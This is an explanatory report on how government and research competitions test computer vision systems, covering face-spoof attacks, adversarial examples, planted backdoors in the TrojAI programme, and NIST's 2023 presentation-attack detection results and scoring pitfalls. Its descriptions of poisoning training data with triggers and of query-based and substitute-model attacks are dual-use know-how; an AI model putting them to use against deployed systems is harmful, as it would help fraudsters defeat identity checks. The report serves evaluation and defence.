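# Government-hosted competitions to find vulnerabilities in widely deployed computer vision systems

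## What these competitions test and how they are scored

Computer vision systems are programs that draw conclusions from images or video, such as whose face a selfie shows or whether a pedestrian is standing in the road. Public bodies in the United States, China, Britain and Singapore have run competitions to find out how these systems fail. The host writes the rules and holds the test data. Companies, researchers and sometimes members of the public submit either attacks or products for the host to attack.

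Some bank apps accept a selfie as proof of identity. When a customer wants to send a large sum, the software compares the face in front of the camera with the portrait on the customer's identity card. The agency that supervises the bank would like to know how often a printed photo of the customer would pass. Vietnam's central bank faced roughly this question in July 2024, days after biometric checks became compulsory for online transfers of 10 million dong (about $393) or more. Still images had reportedly got past the apps. According to Minh Son's *SBV blames high traffic for bank biometric teething troubles* (2024), a deputy governor answered that this had happened at only a few banks, which had temporarily switched off the check to cope with a surge in traffic, and that the problem was over. That may well be true, but the deputy governor gave no rate, and customers had no way to check the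 answer.

Speight, smartphone expert at the British consumer organisation Which?, reported in 2026 that a printed photo had fooled the face unlock on 133 of the 208 phones its laboratories had tested since October 2022. That measured rate of 64% applies to phone locks, and most British banking apps do not rely on the weaker ones, so the agency has to test the bank's own system to find its rate.

Airport gates also use this kind of face matching, and a search version compares one face with a whole gallery. Three other kinds of vision system are widely used. Identity document checks examine a picture of a passport or driving licence for signs of forgery. Deepfake detectors estimate whether software generated or altered an image or video. Driver assistance systems find lanes, signs and obstacles in camera images, often alongside radar or laser sensors. A single product may combine several of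 these. The bank's selfie check probably includes a document check, a face matcher and presentation attack detection (PAD), which tries to tell a live, genuine face from a photo or a mask and which vendors often call liveness detection. Active PAD prompts the user to blink or turn their head, or changes the capture in some other way, while passive PAD only analyses the image it receives.

### How vision systems fail

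Computer vision systems can fail without an attacker when they meet new conditions. A face matcher that works on well-lit portraits may fail in a dim kitchen, and a lane detector may lose the markings in heavy rain. More varied training data often helps with these errors. Deliberately caused failures are harder to test for because the attacker chooses the conditions. They differ mainly in where the attacker interferes with the system.

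In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet or a silicone mask. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a false image straight into the software. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2017), the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, covers only attacks at the sensor and excludes the security of the whole system. A separate European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection. A bank can therefore hold an excellent result under the international standard even though nobody has tested its app against injection. OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, describes a group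 that manipulated victims' phone cameras to defeat banks' face checks, which sounds more like injection than a presentation attack.

Morphs enter earlier, when an authority accepts the reference photo. A morph is a photo blended from two people's faces so that both can match it. If it ends up in a passport, both people can travel on that passport, even if the camera and the matcher at the border work as intended.

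An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered to cause a model to make a mistake. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes an ordinary image classifier that labelled a photograph of a university building as a castle, with 85.8% confidence. After changes too small for a person to notice easily, the same classifier labelled it as a triceratops, with 99.9% confidence. Adversarial examples also work in the physical world. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated attacks on Tesla cars, including one that used a small sticker on the road to make a car veer. Some adversarial examples are also presentation attacks, such as patterned spectacles that an attacker wears in front of the camera to fool a face matcher.

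A backdoor is a hidden fault that someone plants in a model before the product exists, usually by tampering with the training data. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the picture. Ordinary test images almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

Academic work focuses heavily on mathematically optimised adversarial examples, but criminals seem to rely more on other methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). The taxonomy also describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples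 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. A competition that rewards only mathematically optimised attacks could therefore miss most of the attacks the bank will face.

Test designers can address this by writing down a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the bank example, the attacker wants to pass as one particular customer, knows only whether the software accepts or refuses, and can hold a photo up to an ordinary phone a few times before the account locks. This is called black-box access because the attacker sees only the model's outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the model's internals. Many cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to measure the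 worst case. Restricting attackers to black-box access gives only limited protection, because they can develop an attack on a substitute model and use it on the real one, or query the real one many times. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a competition that allows 5,000 tries measures something different from one that allows 5.

### Who brings the system and who brings the attacks

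In an attack contest, the host supplies a system, either a model built for the event or a commercial product, and entrants try to break it. Scoring usually counts successful attacks and often also considers how little the entrant had to change, for example in an image. A major strength of this format is that entrants adapt as they go, as real attackers do.

In a vendor evaluation, companies submit their software, and the host runs its own set of attacks against every entry under identical conditions. Examples include NIST's 2023 test of face-spoof detection and the US Department of Homeland Security's tests of remote identity checks, which began the same year. This format gives comparable results for many products, but the host does not tailor the attacks to any of them.

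Two-sided contests invite both attackers and defenders. Two research contests, neither of them a government event, show how they work. In the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), participants submitted code and the organisers ran it in three optional development rounds and a final round on a secret dataset. Only the final round decided the winners. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) continuously tested new submissions against the five best opposing entries and updated those top-five lists every two weeks. Its organisers also planned to check that a model's answers did not depend on earlier inputs, so that a defender could not win by memorising the clean pictures. Scores in such contests depend on the strength of the opponents, so a defence that beat weak attackers may still be weak.

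These formats have three better-known relatives, and the differences lie mostly in who controls the attacks and who sees the outcome.

| Arrangement | System under test | Source of attacks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack contest | One system from the host, the same for everyone | Entrants, who adapt | A ranking of attackers and a set of working attacks |
| Vendor evaluation | Many products from vendors | The host, from a secret collection | Error rates that buyers can compare |
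| Two-sided contest | Models from defenders | Rival entrants, who adapt | Rankings that depend on who took part |
| Fixed benchmark | Anything anyone cares to run | None, or a published set that stays the same | A score that developers can tune towards |
| Private red team | One client's product | A hired team, which adapts | A confidential report |
| Bug bounty | A vendor's live product | Whoever turns up, on the vendor's terms | A list of flaws, with payment for each |

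A bug bounty comes closest to testing the product in real use, but it produces a list of flaws rather than the rate the agency needs. A private red team could measure a rate, but only for one product at a time, and only the client would see the results. Competitions often test a copy that the vendor prepared for the event, which may differ from the deployed system in version, settings or surroundings.

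The harm from fooling a vision model depends heavily on the rest of the system. In Lohn's example, a car whose vision model mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph limit may still stop if its radar or laser detects crossing traffic. Similarly, a bank that verifies customers by selfie also has device checks, transfer limits and fraud staff. A system can also be vulnerable when its model is sound, for example if the app accepts injected video.

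### Why hosts keep the test data secret

Vendor evaluations depend on sequestered test data, which the host keeps secret so that entrants cannot tune their systems to it. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a NIST presentation, lists sequestered datasets among the features of the agency's face technology benchmarks, along with free entry, worldwide access and black-box testing.

*Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) looks back on academic contests in which competitors processed the test images on their own hardware and sent in predictions, while the organisers withheld only the correct answers. That would be too weak for spoof detection, because anyone holding the images could see which ones show a photo of a photo. It is more secure for competitors to submit their software and for the host to run it on the images. The host can then also use private material, such as passport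 portraits, that it could never hand out.

Entrants can work out the answers in a locked dataset from their scores. If submissions are unlimited, they can change the answer for a single image, submit again and see whether the score moves. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a paper on another vision task, calls unlimited submissions dangerous for this reason. Hosts set quotas, but *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) points out that teams can get round them by coordinating or by registering several times. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024), a guide for organisers by Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, recommends a more robust method. Organisers let entrants practise against a public leaderboard, then pick the winners from a single submission on fresh data, with scores hidden until the end. The guide reports that leaderboard overfitting, in which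 teams fit a system to the test instead of the task, seems largely to have disappeared since organisers adopted this method.

Because the test data are secret, outsiders cannot inspect them and must trust the host's description. Testing on stored images also leaves out the live camera and user, so the result shows only how the software classifies pictures, which is one part of what the app does.

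### Two error rates and one threshold

PAD software can go wrong in two directions, and the international standard defines a rate for each. They are plain fractions:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = attacks accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks presented
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = genuine users flagged as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

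APCER measures security and BPCER measures inconvenience. They are linked because the software gives each image a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the app refuses it.

Suppose a tester presents ten printed photos and ten genuine customers to the bank's app, which scores each from 0 to 100 and refuses any that score at or above the threshold. (The numbers are invented.) The printed photos score 38, 57, 64, 68, 79, 85, 88, 92, 95 and 98. The customers score 2, 4, 7, 9, 13, 20, 26, 34, 45 and 61.

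| Threshold | Photos accepted | APCER | Customers refused | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 70 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The software is the same in every row. A vendor can advertise that no photo got through by choosing a threshold of 30 and leaving out the three customers who were wrongly rejected. APCER and BPCER are each close to meaningless without the other.

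To compare products, a host can fix one error rate and report the other. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports APCER, the share of attacks accepted as genuine, with BPCER, the share of genuine users rejected, held at 1%. This suits an airport gate, where nearly everyone is honest and long queues are a problem. It also reports BPCER with APCER held at 1%, which suits access to a bank account. Vietnam's banks handle about two million transfers a day above the 10 million dong limit, so with one check per transfer, a BPCER of 1% would mean rejecting genuine customers about 20,000 times a day.

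Testers also need to report APCER separately for each kind of attack. If a system catches all 900 printed photos in a test but misses half of the 100 masks, its pooled APCER is 5%, even though its APCER for masks is 50%.

### What a clean result is worth

Now suppose the agency tries 300 printed photos and the app refuses every one. The true acceptance rate may still be above zero. If the app accepts a share *p* of such photos, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which can be quite large when *p* is small. The usual convention is to find the largest *p* for which that chance is still at least 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

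If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%. One photo in a hundred might still pass, and a fraudster allowed 100 independent tries at that rate would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication and might take that as proof of safety. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, applied it to biometric tests and judged that it works well from about 30 trials upwards. With ten trials it gives 30%, against an exact figure of 26%. An agency can also use the rule to plan the size of a test. To show that the rate is at most 0.1%, it needs 3,000 attempts without a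 single success.

The 1% bound assumes that the attempts are independent. Three hundred attempts with ten photos, one phone and one member of staff are not 300 independent trials, so the real bound is higher than 1%, perhaps much higher. In an attack contest the assumption fails altogether, because entrants learn from every refusal. If nobody breaks the system in such a contest, the useful facts are who tried, for how long and with what access, and no simple formula converts those into a success rate.

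The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester tried. Testing 300 printed photos gives no information about the miss rate for masks, morphs or injected video, and even small changes to an attack can matter. In NIST's 2023 test, four algorithms missed none of 1,417 images of printed or on-screen photos, which by the rule of three puts the true miss rate below about 0.2%. When NIST zoomed in on the same kind of attack, so that the edge of the photo and the hands holding it were out of view, the best of the four missed 0.5% and another missed 2.8%.

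## Contests on models built for the purpose

The organisers of research contests held between 2017 and 2021 worked out many of the rules an attack contest needs, often by discovering how an entrant could score well without building anything secure. None of these contests tested a product. The organisers made the models for the event or took them from entrants and published papers, so the scores reflect the research methods of the time. TrojAI, a US government programme that began in 2020, also used purpose-built models, but its host planted faults in some of them and asked entrants to build software to find the faulty ones.

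### Averages and worst cases in 2017

Google's research group Google Brain ran a contest between attacks and defences in 2017 at NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Entrants submitted 107 defences, 91 attacks designed to cause any mistake and 65 designed to cause a specific one. Each picture had a limit, between 4 and 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, on how much an attack could change any colour value. Attacks could not query the defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished pictures and scored each defence by the share of altered pictures it labelled correctly.

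The winning defence, from Tsinghua University, averaged 95.3% across all attacks. After the contest, the organisers also scored each defence against the single attack that damaged it most. By that measure the winner scored only 11.8%, according to the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, and the best score, 53.6%, went to the defence that had finished 24th. A high average can hide this kind of weakness because it gives a defence credit for stopping dozens of weak attacks, when a real attacker needs only one that works.

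The Tsinghua team filtered the attacker's noise out of each picture before classifying it. The organisers pointed out that defences of this kind fail once the attacker knows about them, so the 95.3% applies only to attackers unaware of the defence. Scoring was stricter in a follow-up contest in 2018, where a defence got credit for a picture only if it classified it correctly against every attacker. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the winner, which scored 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers.

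### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, step by step

The main 2018 contest at NIPS, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, let attackers query the models. Its organisers, led by the University of Tübingen, argued in their proposal that defending against generic attacks is much simpler than defending against attacks tailored to one model.

Every model in the contest sorted small pictures, 64 pixels square, into 200 categories. Entrants could submit a model to the defence track or an attack to either of two attack tracks, one for causing any mistake and the other for causing a chosen mistake. For each picture, an attack could send the model up to 1,000 inputs and received only the label for each. It then returned the altered picture closest to the original that still fooled the model.

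The organisers banned models from keeping a record of earlier pictures and also required them to give the same answer every time they were given the same picture. If answers could vary at random, an attack that works by following the border between two labels would no longer be able to locate it, and the model would look robust without being any harder to fool.

The score measured how much an attack had to change a picture to fool the model. The organisers measured this change as the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. For each picture, they kept the smallest distance that any of the five best attacks had achieved. If the model mislabelled the unaltered picture, the distance was zero, according to the contest page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018). The model's score was the median of these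 distances, and higher was better.

The table shows how this works for one model, with five pictures, three attacks and invented distances.

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pizza (mislabelled from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthouse | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Parking meter | 1.4 | failed | 1.7 | 1.4 |

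In order, the smallest distances are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, so the model scores the median, 1.2. Without attack B, the smallest distance for the bus would be 1.9 and the score would rise to 1.4, although the model would be the same. The median can also hide poor performance on some pictures. If the model had also mislabelled the dog before any attack, it would have started with two of the five pictures wrong and still scored 1.2.

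An attack's score was the median of its distances, pooled over the five best models. Lower scores were better, and each failure counted as a large fixed distance. On this one model, A would come first with 1.4, ahead of B with 1.5 and C with 1.7. The rule favours attacks that work fairly well everywhere, but a fraudster might prefer C because it found the smallest change for two of the pictures.

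The three tracks drew well over 3,000 submissions, from 352 participants in the defence track and 96 and 63 in the two attack tracks. The organisers calculated that testing 100 attacks against 100 models, with 200 pictures and 1,000 queries each, could take up to 925 days on a single graphics processor. They cut this to at most 82 days by dropping the weaker half of the field after each of several short rounds. They had planned to update the list of top opponents every two weeks but did so only twice before the final.

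A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the defence track. It beat the runner-up by 11.41% in distance, according to a copy of the team's project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The organisers then gave four attacks white-box access to the three best defences. Under these attacks, the defences kept only a small part of their large gains over the baseline models, according to the organisers' results chapter for the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*. Much of the score of a defence that withstands 1,000 black-box queries may therefore come from the query limit.

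The winning attacks also made that limit look less protective, because with 1,000 queries they came much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the organisers' starting examples had. Most of the winning teams developed their attacks on substitute models that they ran themselves, then used the queries to refine them. The team that came second in causing chosen mistakes trained no substitutes of its own and combined two models that the organisers had provided as starting points.

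### Bird or bicycle

Limiting how much an attacker may change a picture makes scoring easy, but real attackers have no reason to respect the limit. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, proposed a contest without one. A model would answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each picture, and attackers could submit any picture that unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle.

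At least three people would judge each submitted picture, and all had to be certain what it showed. They would reject toys and drawings, as well as objects that ran off the edge, were partly hidden or filled less than half the frame. If the judges agreed that a picture showed a bicycle and the model confidently answered "bird", that one error broke the defence. A model could always abstain on a strange picture without penalty. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the rules let it abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and required it to label the rest correctly.

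Attackers would get the model and all its code, and the organisers would publish successful attacks every week so that defenders could respond. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers put a bounty on it. This rule is closer to what a security buyer wants than an average score is. A bank's selfie check could also abstain by passing doubtful cases to staff, and a fraudster needs only one confident error to get through.

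The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, and showed that a good result in it would mean little. They wrote a defence of a few lines that added random noise to the picture and returned only all-or-nothing answers. It completely stopped two of the attacks, yet the organisers called it uninteresting. The third attack rotated and shifted pictures. In an easier version of the task with two handwritten digits, a baseline trained to resist small pixel changes labelled every ordinary digit correctly but none of the rotated and shifted ones, according to the leaderboard on the contest's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*.

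On birds and bicycles, an ordinary classifier got between 1.6% and 4.0% right against the two attacks that altered pixels. By December 2019 an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato had scored 100% against all three attacks. The leaderboard counted only the 80% of pictures on which each model was most confident. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, dates the last code change to September 2020 and still describes the launch as upcoming. The full contest seems never to have opened, so the 90-day rule remains untried and nobody had the chance there to try to break the warm-up entry that scored 100%.

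### Retesting published defences in 2021

Researchers who publish a defence usually test it themselves, and they have little incentive to find an attack that defeats it. In 2021 Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Alibaba invited outsiders to look for such attacks. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that more than 1,600 teams took part. Entrants wrote white-box attacks and tested them on 15 defences from published papers. The top 100 teams then had to attack another 15 that the organisers had kept secret, so an attack tuned to the first set could lose its advantage.

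An attack's score was the average percentage of pictures that the 15 defences mislabelled, including any they would have mislabelled without an attack. Each attack could use only a tightly limited amount of computation and alter a picture only very slightly. In the first stage, a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) scored 46.18 and the eventual winner scored 52.53. A tester who ran only PGD would therefore have estimated the defences' accuracy under attack at about 54%, when a better attack reduced it to about 47%.

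That gap of six points is a fairly narrow measure of how much weak testing can overstate a defence's strength. The contest compared attacks with each other and didn't check each defence against the figure in its own paper. The organisers also admitted only models trained on adversarial examples, arguably the most effective approach. Most other kinds of defence had soon failed against stronger attacks or attacks designed for them, so weak testing had probably overstated their strength far more.

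The top six teams finished within about 0.2 points of each other. The third-placed team estimated that attacks succeeded easily on about half of the pictures and almost never on another 40%, which left the teams competing over the remaining 10%. Researchers kept finding better attacks, so the close scores don't show that the attacks had nearly reached the true limit. A year before the contest, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had published AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and it counts a model as robust on a picture only if all four fail. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) then had a program choose the combination of attacks and ran it on 45 leading defences. For 29 of them, it gave a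 stricter estimate of robustness than the best one known until then.

AutoAttack nevertheless remains a popular test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on it. Its changes to a picture are small, but they sometimes make the original label wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people looked at pictures altered by AutoAttack and the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of them. A model that "fails" on such a picture may be giving the same answer a person would. The bird-or-bicycle judges would have dealt with this problem.

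### TrojAI: finding planted backdoors

In all of these contests, entrants attack a model that works as its builder intended. TrojAI dealt with backdoors instead. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. NIST hosted the public leaderboard. The threat model involved a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside developer, cannot see how the developer trained it and must decide whether to trust it.

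The host therefore needed a large supply of models whose history it knew. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 of them over the whole programme, about half with backdoors. The programme began with image classification and later added other fields, including language and cybersecurity. In the early image rounds, the testers trained models to recognise objects such as traffic signs, which they had pasted onto photographs of streets. To create a backdoor, they put a mark such as a red polygon on some training pictures and gave those pictures a false label. The finished model recognised signs correctly unless the mark was present.

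Over time the triggers became harder to find. Some worked only on one kind of sign, others only in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a single model could have up to four triggers. To make sure a model had learned the intended fault, the testers also put the mark on other signs and kept their labels correct. IARPA (2024) notes that outside a contest, a trigger could be something natural that is present only when the attacker wants it to be.

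In the first image round, in June 2020, entrants could practise on 1,000 models, and the host kept another 200 secret. In the fifth, in September 2022, they had only 288 to practise on, and the host kept 432 secret. Two more rounds used object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them. Entrants submitted their detection software, and NIST ran it on machines without internet access so that nobody could extract the secret models. IARPA paid several teams to take part, but anyone could enter.

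For each model, the software estimated the probability of a backdoor. The early leaderboards scored these estimates by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. One that is 90% sure every time and right nine times out of ten scores 0.33. If it gave the same verdicts with 99% certainty, it would score 0.47, because the one wrong verdict in ten would raise the average loss far more. A score that penalizes overconfidence is useful for a buyer who has to decide how much to rely on a warning. Some later rounds highlighted a different measure, the chance that the software rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

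Two approaches did well. The first looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are weaker in large models. The second, trigger inversion, searches for a pattern that would activate the backdoor. It needs much more computation, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

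False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two signs, or one that is easy to fool with an adversarial example, looks much like a model with a backdoor. The testers tried to avoid this confusion by making their models accurate and hard to fool. They left a further 28,235 models out of the rounds because they were either not accurate enough or surplus. Entrants still had to build filters to remove false alarms.

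In their final assessment of the programme, Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is feasible but difficult, and that a method which works on images often fails in another field. Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues also admit that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped. These admissions are more credible because they ran the programme or took part in it, and so had reason to present it favourably. They recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before any critical use, and that organisations never rely on a single safeguard.

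### Are the threats too artificial?

One objection is that these contests measure threats that hardly anyone faces. A fraudster holding a photo up to a bank's app does not care whether it differs from the original by 1.2 or 1.4, and the account would probably lock long before the thousandth try. The 2017 and 2018 attacks also fed digital pictures directly to the model, without a camera. A backdoor triggered by a coloured polygon on a synthetic traffic sign is also very different from whatever a foreign intelligence service might plant.

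The organisers could reply that exact measurement requires this kind of control. Nobody knows how many commercial vision models have backdoors, so if a buyer ran a detector on a hundred of them and it flagged three, the buyer could not tell how many it had missed. NIST could count the misses because it knew which models had backdoors. Similarly, Google's organisers found the gap between 95.3% and 11.8% only because they could run every attack against every defence, which few vendors would allow with a product on sale.

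I think this reply succeeds for comparisons between methods, but it doesn't turn the scores into estimates of real risk.

NIST warns that the leaderboard results apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate how well a detector works in general.

The host's record of which models contain trojans is not fully reliable. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned by accident from the training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these just like a planted trigger. When a detector flags a model recorded as clean, the host scores it as a false alarm, but the detector may have found a real weakness.

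The reliability of a detector's alarms also depends on what share of the models it checks have backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 90% of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 on the market had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and a buyer who rejected every flagged model would reject about 110 clean models for each backdoored one caught.

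## NIST's 2023 test of face-spoof detection

In 2023 NIST tested software written by outside developers, mostly companies that sell face checks, whereas in TrojAI the host built the models itself. Developers worldwide could submit up to two algorithms each from 3 January to 28 February, and 45 developers submitted a total of 82. Ngan and colleagues, who ran the test and published the results that September, describe the entries as prototypes, so a score may not apply to the version the vendor was selling at the time.

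Every entry was passive PAD software. NIST had chosen this scope in 2022, when it asked for comments on a draft plan. Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reports that the draft excluded PAD that relies on special hardware, which the US Department of Homeland Security intended to cover in a later project.

### Two tasks and nine kinds of attack

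The test had two tasks. In impersonation, the attacker wants to pass as a particular person, for example to get into that person's bank account. In evasion, the attacker wants to avoid being recognised, perhaps because they are on a watchlist or want to enrol a second time under a new name. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on impersonation and 27 of them on evasion as well.

NIST kept about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine presentations on its own computers. The evasion task included nine types of attack, five of which also appeared in the impersonation task. The number of images per type ranged from 105 to 6,473. All the images came from a colour camera in a fixed position and showed one cooperative person, roughly centred, with a neutral expression, which is easier for the software to handle than selfies taken in uncontrolled settings.

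Developers sent compiled code to NIST, which ran it and gave each developer a report card. For each picture, the code returned a score between −1 (certainly genuine) and +1 (certainly an attack). NIST then summarised each algorithm by the two measures described earlier. The one for a border gate is the share of attacks missed when 1% of genuine users are flagged, and the one for a bank is the share of genuine users flagged when 1% of attacks are missed.

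### A wide spread, even on printed photos

Four of the 82 algorithms missed none of the ordinary printed or on-screen photos at a 1% false-alarm rate, but half missed more than 40% of them. A buyer therefore learns very little about an algorithm from its vendor's participation in NIST's test alone.

The strong algorithms also had very different weaknesses. The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that each of four strong algorithms missed when set to flag 1% of genuine users. ID R&D is American, CyberLink Taiwanese, Kakao Brain South Korean and STCON Saudi. The last column shows the result when NIST added the four scores and treated the sum as a single score.

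| Attack | Pictures | ID R&D | CyberLink | Kakao Brain | STCON | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or on-screen photo | 1,417 | 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Same kind of attack, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 60% | 3.1% | 6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% | 1% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 10% | 18% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 42% | 13% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
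| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 42% | 1.2% | 6% | 72% | 0.6% |

On the zoomed pictures, CyberLink's miss rate rose from 1.6% to 60%, which suggests that its software had relied heavily on the edge of the photo or the hands holding it. An algorithm from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics, one of the four with a perfect score on ordinary photos, missed 22% of the zoomed ones. Ngan and colleagues write in their summary that error rates rose for all algorithms, but their full tables contain exceptions among the weaker entries, including one from the Swiss company PXL Vision whose miss rate fell from 37% to 19%. Error rates did rise for the leading algorithms, and since a fraudster can choose how to frame a photo, the zoomed figures are probably the better guide for a bank.

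Some of the zeros are also less certain than they look. NIST's tables give STCON's miss rate for silicone masks as 0 ± 0 because NIST estimated the uncertainty by resampling the scores, and resampling 207 detected masks can never produce a missed one. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.4%, or higher if the 207 pictures show only a few different masks.

### Evasion was harder

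In the evasion task, the best algorithm against undisclosed attack type 4, from Kasikorn Labs, part of a Thai banking group, still missed 62% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best algorithms had miss rates below 1% only for protective face masks, ordinary photos and another undisclosed type. Kakao Brain's two algorithms missed 0% and 2% of attacks of that last type, and the next best, from another developer, missed 34%.

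NIST reused the impersonation attacks in the evasion task, reasoning that someone trying to look like another person is also trying not to look like themselves. CyberLink's algorithm missed 13% of the 619 type 4 pictures in the impersonation task and 63% of the same pictures in the evasion task. Results were generally better in the impersonation task, and Ngan and colleagues take the differences as evidence that developers tuned each function to particular kinds of attack. A border agency screening for people on a watchlist therefore can't rely on a vendor's impersonation score.

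### Why one ranking is not enough

The still-image results comprised 16 tables with two rankings each, for a total of 32 rankings. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* counted ten developers that topped at least one. On undisclosed type 1, an entry from the British company iProov ranked first on the bank's measure, wrongly flagging 6.9% of genuine users when it missed 1% of attacks. But it tied for last on the border gate's measure, with a miss rate of 100%.

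The 100% miss rate resulted from a scoring rule. When an algorithm failed to process a picture, NIST treated the failure as an alarm with the maximum score. The iProov entry failed on 1.6% of genuine pictures, so no useful threshold could bring its false alarms down to 1%, and NIST recorded it as missing every attack. The rule is sensible because it stops developers from improving their scores by refusing difficult pictures, but the 100% figure does not mean that the software was unable to detect attacks.

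The cut-off hurt two algorithms from the Spanish company FacePhi even more. NIST recorded both as missing every ordinary photo at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1.1% for one and 1.2% for the other, they would have caught 99% of the photos. This is probably because they gave their highest score to slightly more than 1% of genuine pictures. Anyone who looked only at the first ranking would have rejected two very good detectors of printed photos.

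The bank's measure is also weak because NIST calculated it separately for each type of attack, in effect giving the software a new threshold for each one. A real bank doesn't know which attack is coming, so it has to choose one threshold for all of them. Suppose it wanted to miss no more than 1% of each of the five impersonation types and of the zoomed photos. Based on NIST's full tables, the best single algorithm would have been the same iProov entry, and it would have wrongly flagged about 38% of genuine users. No bank could run a service that way, so it would have to accept more missed attacks or add other checks.

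### Combining scores and using video

Combining the four algorithms in the table would have cut that 38% to about 16%. NIST added up the four scores for each picture without weighting them. If one algorithm gives a mask a low score but the other three give it high scores, the total can still be high enough to trigger an alarm. On undisclosed type 1, the best single algorithm missed 7% and the combination missed 0.4%. On type 7, ID R&D and STCON performed badly on their own, but adding their scores to those of the other two still produced a better result than any single entry.

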